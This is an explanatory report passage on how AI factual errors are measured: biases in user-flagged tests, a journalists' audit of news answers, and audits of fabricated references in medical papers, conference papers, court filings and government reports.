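A user can flag an error only after noticing it. In *GPT-5 Is Making Huge Factual Errors, Users Say*, published about a month after the model's release, Al-Sibai quoted a user who had caught GPT-5 giving badly wrong figures for countries' economic output and wondered how often they had accepted other wrong answers without checking. Large errors in well-known statistics are relatively easy to notice, but a reader who didn't know a firm would probably not complain about a company profile that placed it in Lyon instead of Grenoble.

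Progress on the errors users report can overstate progress on all errors. Suppose a model makes 1,000 errors, of which users could notice 400, and they report 20 of those. A new version halves the noticeable errors to 200 but still makes 600 that users couldn't notice. In a test on the 20 reported errors, it would probably repeat about 10, which looks like a 50% improvement. The total number of errors fell by only 20%, from 1,000 to 800.

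OpenAI's first measure partly addresses this problem because the grader checks the whole response and may find errors that the user overlooked. But the conversations are still ones in which a user noticed something wrong, so they probably over-represent subjects that users know about or can easily look up.

The comparison can also favour the newer model. Suppose an old and a new model each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, with 30 of those questions in common, and always repeat their mistakes. Users of the old model flag all 100 of its mistakes. When OpenAI runs both models on the flagged questions, the old one gets all 100 wrong and the new one gets 30 wrong. The new model seems to make 70% fewer errors, although the two are equally accurate on the full 1,000. The new model's other 70 errors are on questions the old model answered correctly, so nobody flagged them.

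If many of the flagged conversations in the GPT-5.6 test were originally with GPT-5.5, the test was biased against GPT-5.5. The bias would be smaller if they were with much older models. OpenAI says only that the conversations came from its "prior models".

Users can also flag a true claim because they wrongly believe it is false. Unless OpenAI removes such cases, a model that gives the correct answer again will seem to have repeated an error.

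### Journalists' checks of news answers

Experts who don't work for the developer can find errors that ordinary users miss. In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity news questions in 14 languages. They assessed more than 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and separation of fact from opinion.

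The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, with serious ones such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions in 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing.

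The 20% figure is the relevant one for factual errors, because the 45% also counts badly sourced answers, which can still be true. OpenAI's grader found a major error in a similar share of GPT-4o's responses, 20.6%, but this may be a coincidence. The journalists asked only about news, which changes quickly, and combined the results of four assistants. They may also have used different criteria to separate major errors from minor ones.

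The journalists' figures aren't exact counts either, because experts and published reports can both be wrong. The broadcasters also have a stake in the results, since AI assistants compete with them for audiences and use their reporting.

### What each kind of check can find

These three approaches find different errors. The table assumes that the checkers are reasonably good at recognising errors.

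| | Random sample of conversations | Conversations flagged by users | Answers checked by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate for ordinary use | Yes | No | Only if the questions are typical of ordinary use |
| Errors that users didn't notice | Yes | Only if they occur alongside one that a user reported | Yes |
| Very rare errors | Seldom | Yes, if users can recognise them | Seldom |

Flagged conversations are most useful for finding rare errors. Suppose a chatbot gives one kind of dangerous medical advice once in every 10,000 responses. A random sample of 1,000 responses has only about a 10% chance of including a case, and a panel that checked 3,000 typical responses would have about a 26% chance of seeing one. Ten million responses would include about 1,000 cases. Even if users recognised and reported only 1% of them, the developer would receive about ten reports.

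A developer could combine the approaches by having outside experts recheck a random sample of the claims that its grader accepted. If the grader rejected 45 of 1,000 claims and the experts found errors in 2% of the sample, there would be about 19 more errors among the 955 accepted claims. Without such a check, nobody can tell how far a measured error rate like 4.5% is below the true rate.

OpenAI itself measured the error rates and improvements it reports, and outsiders can't repeat the tests on ChatGPT conversations because the conversations are private. They can repeat part of the GPT-5 evaluation, since LongFact and FActScore are public and OpenAI published its grading instructions for that part. The EBU and BBC figures are independent of the companies whose assistants they describe, but they come from mid-2025, before GPT-5 was released.

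## Audits of published documents and how their errors came to light

Published papers, court filings and government reports list their sources, so anyone can look up each one without access to the model or its developer's data. This has let researchers count one kind of error, references to works that don't exist, across millions of documents.

An invented reference is a factual error even if the sentence it supports is true. CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find* describes how an AI app inserted one into a paper by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University while he was using it to polish the text. The fake citation got through several layers of peer review before an editor caught it. Topaz explained that this happens when an author writes a statement and then asks AI for a source.

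### The audit in The Lancet

Topaz and colleagues then checked the references in PubMed Central's Open Access collection, a free archive of biomedical papers, and published the results in The Lancet in May 2026. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), the audit covered 2,471,758 papers from January 2023 to 18 February 2026, with 125.6 million references. The researchers checked the 97.1 million that carried an identifier, a number that leads to one paper's record in a database.

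CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how a program fetched the record for each identifier and compared it with the title and other details in the reference. If they didn't match, a series of filters removed harmless differences. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) adds that the researchers used AI to tell fabrications from differences such as informally abbreviated titles. They then searched for the remaining suspicious references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar.

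A reference might name a study of asthma in bakers while its identifier leads to a paper on knee surgery. If any of the databases contained the asthma study, the researchers counted this as a reference error, since someone had attached the wrong identifier. If none did, they counted the reference as fabricated.

Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* reports 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. (Retraction Watch gives 4,406, probably because someone swapped two digits.) Of the 2,810 papers, 2,564 had one or two fabricated references and 246 had three or more. One paper, on a type of urinary surgery, had 18 fabricated references out of 30. The fabricated references fitted the paper's narrow topic, named real urologists as authors and gave 2023 or 2024 as the year of publication.

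The twelvefold growth that news reports often mention is in the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which rose from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose about tenfold, from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The researchers searched all the papers in the same way, so the growth doesn't come from more thorough searching in later years. They acknowledge that changes in journal indexing may have contributed.

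Review articles, which summarise earlier research, had a fabrication rate 57% higher than other papers. This could be because they usually cite more works and so had more chances to include a fake one.

At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of these papers. About 45 had received a correction, a retraction or some other step, which may have had nothing to do with the references. CBS News reports that none of the mistakes had been corrected. The 98.4% figure dates from before the audit was published, so it doesn't show how publishers responded to it.

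Experts disagree about whether publishers should retract a paper with an invented reference. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of medical journals, think they should. Topaz told Retraction Watch that a correction may be enough if the reference is incidental to the findings.

### Why the count is a minimum

The researchers estimated their system's precision at 91% but didn't estimate its recall. If that precision applies to the final list, about 360 of the 4,046 references are to real works. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the researchers had validated the approach on 500 records but that considerable detail about the method was missing.

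The system probably missed many fabricated references because it left out the 28.5 million references (23%) that had no identifier. A nonexistent study has no identifier of its own, so a reference to one could enter the audit only if it carried another paper's identifier. One reader who commented on Retraction Watch's article suspects that publishers' software added many of these identifiers by matching references too loosely. The same reader reports searching reference lists for the placeholder authors "J. Doe" and "J. Smith" together and finding over 300 suspicious papers. This claim is unreviewed, but others could repeat the search.

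Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, avoided the problem by searching for titles instead of identifiers. They collected 111 million references from about 2.5 million papers. Most of the papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, archives whose papers may not have been peer reviewed. The rest were a 10% random sample of recent papers in PubMed Central.

Searches of two large databases matched 95.1% of the references. GPT-4o-mini then removed references that were unlikely to be academic works, such as news articles, and helped correct titles that a program had misread. This left 1.54% unmatched, which the researchers looked up in Google Scholar.

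Many unmatched references are to real works that the databases don't include. Zhao and colleagues therefore compared the share of unmatched references with the share before language models came into wide use, instead of labeling individual references as invented. If 1.0% had no match in 2022 and 1.3% had none in 2025, for example, they would attribute the extra 0.3 percentage points to hallucination.

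By August 2025, the extra share was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers social science and law. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four archives would have gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

The two audits' estimates of invented references in PubMed Central differ by a factor of more than 20. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 in August 2025, while the rate Topaz and colleagues found in late 2025 would give about 340 in an average month's papers.

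Part of the gap must come from the references without identifiers, which only Zhao and colleagues included. But their estimate would be too high if authors have started citing more real works that databases don't cover. It could be too low because they accepted a title if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, so an invented work would pass if enough authors had copied the reference from each other. They found that such entries, which exist only as citations, have become much more common since 2024.

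The number of invented references an audit finds also depends on how it defines them. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of papers on computing education, describes a reference with a real title and the correct conference but entirely wrong authors. The auditors counted it as hallucinated, but a search for the title alone would have missed the error.

### What reviewers and checking tools miss

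Most hallucinated references get past moderators and peer reviewers. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv pass its moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists. The researchers also checked the journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv papers that had contained unmatched references, and 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there after peer review and editing.

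Reviewers at leading AI conferences have missed invented references. The company GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers accepted by the NeurIPS conference in 2025, and its staff confirmed 100 invented references in 53 of them, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026). Three to five expert reviewers had read each paper. GPTZero sells AI-detection software, so it benefits from publicity about such errors, but it published every reference it had flagged, which lets others check them.

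For *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) looked at every paper from three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. They found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference, half of them from EMNLP 2025, the most recent conference.

Software can screen references quickly, but the ones it flags need checking by hand. *Testing Our Foundations* started with 464 suspicious references and confirmed that 30 of them, in 14 papers, were hallucinated. It counted only references that could be verified as fabricated, so some of the other 434 may be fabricated too.

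In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) measured how often citation-checking tools are wrong by running five of them on 104 references they had checked by hand. Thirty-three of the references had a problem, such as a wrong title, mismatched authors or a source they couldn't verify. The percentages in this table come from their counts.

| Tool | Problem references caught (recall) | Flags that were right (precision) |
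|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 of 33 (97%) | 32 of 68 (47%) |
| CheckIfExist | 31 of 33 (94%) | 31 of 65 (48%) |
| Hallucinator | 29 of 33 (88%) | 29 of 57 (51%) |
| HalRef | 24 of 33 (73%) | 24 of 77 (31%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 of 33 (55%) | 18 of 38 (47%) |

Flagging all 104 references would have had a precision of 32%, slightly higher than HalRef's. Some of the false alarms occurred because the software misread references in PDF files or because the databases had gaps.

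RefChecker's precision would be far lower on ordinary papers. It wrongly flagged 36 of the 71 sound references, about half. If three in 1,000 references were invented, which is close to Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central, it would probably flag all three along with about 500 real ones.

### Invented cases in court filings

Lawyers cite earlier court decisions to support their arguments, and a judge or opponent can look these up. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material made up by AI. The list leaves out mere allegations, except for some decisions where the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. Charlotin warns that it doesn't track all fake citations.

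The list had 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that it had 2,203 by October, 1,264 of them dating from 2026. Unlike the growth in the Lancet audit, this increase could partly reflect more checking, because judges and lawyers who have read about fake citations are more likely to look for them.

Opponents in a lawsuit have a strong reason to check each other's citations. They often point out invented cases, though judges sometimes find them first, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. It is unclear how often each happens. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn studied 114 American cases from Charlotin's list that involved lawyers. She included errors identified by opposing counsel, the court or both, but didn't count each group separately.

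In several cases, opponents missed the errors. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) describes a California appeal court that fined a lawyer for invented citations but refused to award the other side any of the money, because that side's lawyers hadn't alerted the court. Reason's *AI in Court* describes another Californian case, in which invented decisions from one side's filing ended up in the trial court's order. The losing side's lawyer didn't notice in time, and an appeal court upheld the order.

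A third example comes from UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*. While preparing for a hearing, an appeal court noticed that a brief cited at least three cases that appeared not to exist. Ten other citations misrepresented the law. One of the judges asked the opposing lawyer why he hadn't raised the errors.

In that brief, misdescribed cases outnumbered invented ones by about three to one. In Charlotin's list as a whole, however, fabricated citations were the most common type of incident up to December 2025, ahead of misrepresented precedents and false quotations, according to Social Science Space. The table compares the brief with two entries from Charlotin's list.

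| Filing | Invented cases | False quotations | Real cases or rules misdescribed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mata v. Avianca, 2023 | 10 | 1 | 7 |
| Martin v. Hawaii, 2024 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Brief described by UIC Law Library | At least 3 | Not counted separately | 10 |

Three filings are too few to estimate a ratio, but they show that misdescribed law can be about as common as invented cases, or more common, when a court has reason to read the whole filing closely. If a court finds one invented case and rejects the filing without reading the real cases it cites, any errors in how the filing describes those cases never reach the list.

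Mata v. Avianca, an American injury claim against an airline, shows why citations have to be checked against an independent source. When the opposing lawyers and the court questioned cases made up by ChatGPT, the lawyers who had cited them supplied copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the fake cases.

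### Two official reports

In July 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte issued a report for the Australian government on a computer system used to penalise welfare recipients. Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, discovered errors in the report when he noticed a reference to a book that a colleague had supposedly written. He knew her field and had never heard of the book. Deloitte and the government had not caught the error before publication.

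A corrected version replaced the report on 26 September, 84 days after the date of the original. According to a note in the new version, quoted by Willison (2025), it corrected citations and reference list entries and amended the summary of the Amato proceeding, a real court case about welfare debts. The original report therefore contained both faulty references and an incorrect description of a real source. Finding the incorrect description required knowing the case or reading about it.

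The note adds that the changes didn't affect the report's findings or recommendations. That could be true if the references were incidental, but readers would have to check the evidence behind each finding to know.

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, published threat reports with incorrect footnotes. In one report, 26 of 492 footnotes were wrong, or about 5%. A reviewer who checked ten at random would have had a 42% chance of finding at least one error, and checking 50 would have raised the chance to 94%. At a minute each, 50 checks would have taken less than an hour.

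### Why invented references dominate the record

Checking whether a work exists takes a minute or two and requires no knowledge of the subject. Retraction Watch reported that a librarian found that 12 of the 14 references in an article on bowel surgery didn't exist. Checking whether a real source supports a claim requires obtaining, reading and understanding the source, and experts may still disagree about what it shows.

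Invented references can seem more common than real ones that don't support their claims, because they take less time to detect. Suppose a report has 200 references, of which 5 are invented and 20 are real works that don't support the claims they are attached to. An auditor who spends a minute checking that each reference exists finds all five invented ones in 200 minutes. If reading a source properly takes 20 minutes, another 200 minutes covers only ten, and the auditor can expect to find about one that is misused. The audit then records five invented references and one misused source, although misused sources are four times as common.

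Something similar probably happens in the real record. Zhao and colleagues say that invented titles are the easiest form of the problem to detect and that the misuse of real sources is more common. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that the Lancet audit had picked "low-hanging fruit". He thinks inaccurate, biased or incomplete AI-generated citations are a bigger problem, and that researchers are far from being able to detect them.

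The audits of references also leave out false claims that have no citation. Like conversations flagged by users, the lists of court cases and corrected reports contain only errors that someone noticed.

### What the counts can show about AI

These counts measure errors in published documents, not how often language models make them. Zhao and colleagues report that, in experiments that tested models directly, the models hallucinated between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references they generated, with wide variation between models and over time. The rates in published documents are far lower, partly because authors find most of their references without AI and partly because they remove some of the fake ones.

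Two models that invent references at different rates could lead to the same published rate if authors check the worse model's output more carefully. Suppose a journal prints 100,000 references, 100 of them invented. Authors might have taken 2,000 references from a model that invents 30% of them, then caught and deleted 500 of the 600 fakes. Or they might have taken 500 from a model that invents 20% and deleted none of the 100 fakes.

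Auditors also usually infer the role of AI. Topaz and colleagues couldn't determine what caused any particular fabrication. Besides careless use of AI, they mention deliberate misconduct and paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent or poor-quality papers) as possible causes. In one surgical journal, the same two authors were at the core of 11 papers that together contained 15 fabricated references, a pattern that fits a paper mill. These explanations overlap, because a paper mill can also use a language model.

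Both audits found that invented references rose sharply from mid-2024, which suggests but does not prove that AI produced them. Topaz and colleagues attribute the delay after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 to the 100 to 200 days it takes to publish a paper. That alone would put the rise in 2023, so their explanation also requires that many researchers started using AI tools later. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rise came with newer tools that search the web and generate citations automatically.

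Zhao and colleagues also found that invented references were more common in fields where the wording of abstracts suggested heavier use of AI, with a correlation of 0.44. The same relationship held across individual papers. This is good evidence that AI causes much of the increase, but it doesn't show which references a model wrote.

Court records often give only indirect evidence that AI was used. Only 34 of the 114 cases Pfefferkorn studied named the AI tool. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 587 American entries involving lawyers on Charlotin's list in October 2026. Of these, 321 listed the tool as "Implied" and 145 as "Unidentified". Some of those lawyers may have admitted to using AI without naming the product, so AI's role wasn't necessarily in doubt in every case.

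Courts don't always determine whether AI produced a false citation. In 2024, Spain's Constitutional Court reprimanded a lawyer for citing 19 nonexistent decisions that he attributed to the court. He blamed a database error but gave no evidence. According to Charlotin, the court noted that the citations could have come from AI, from disorganised use of a database or from the lawyer's own invention. It decided that the origin didn't matter because he had a duty to check the citations.
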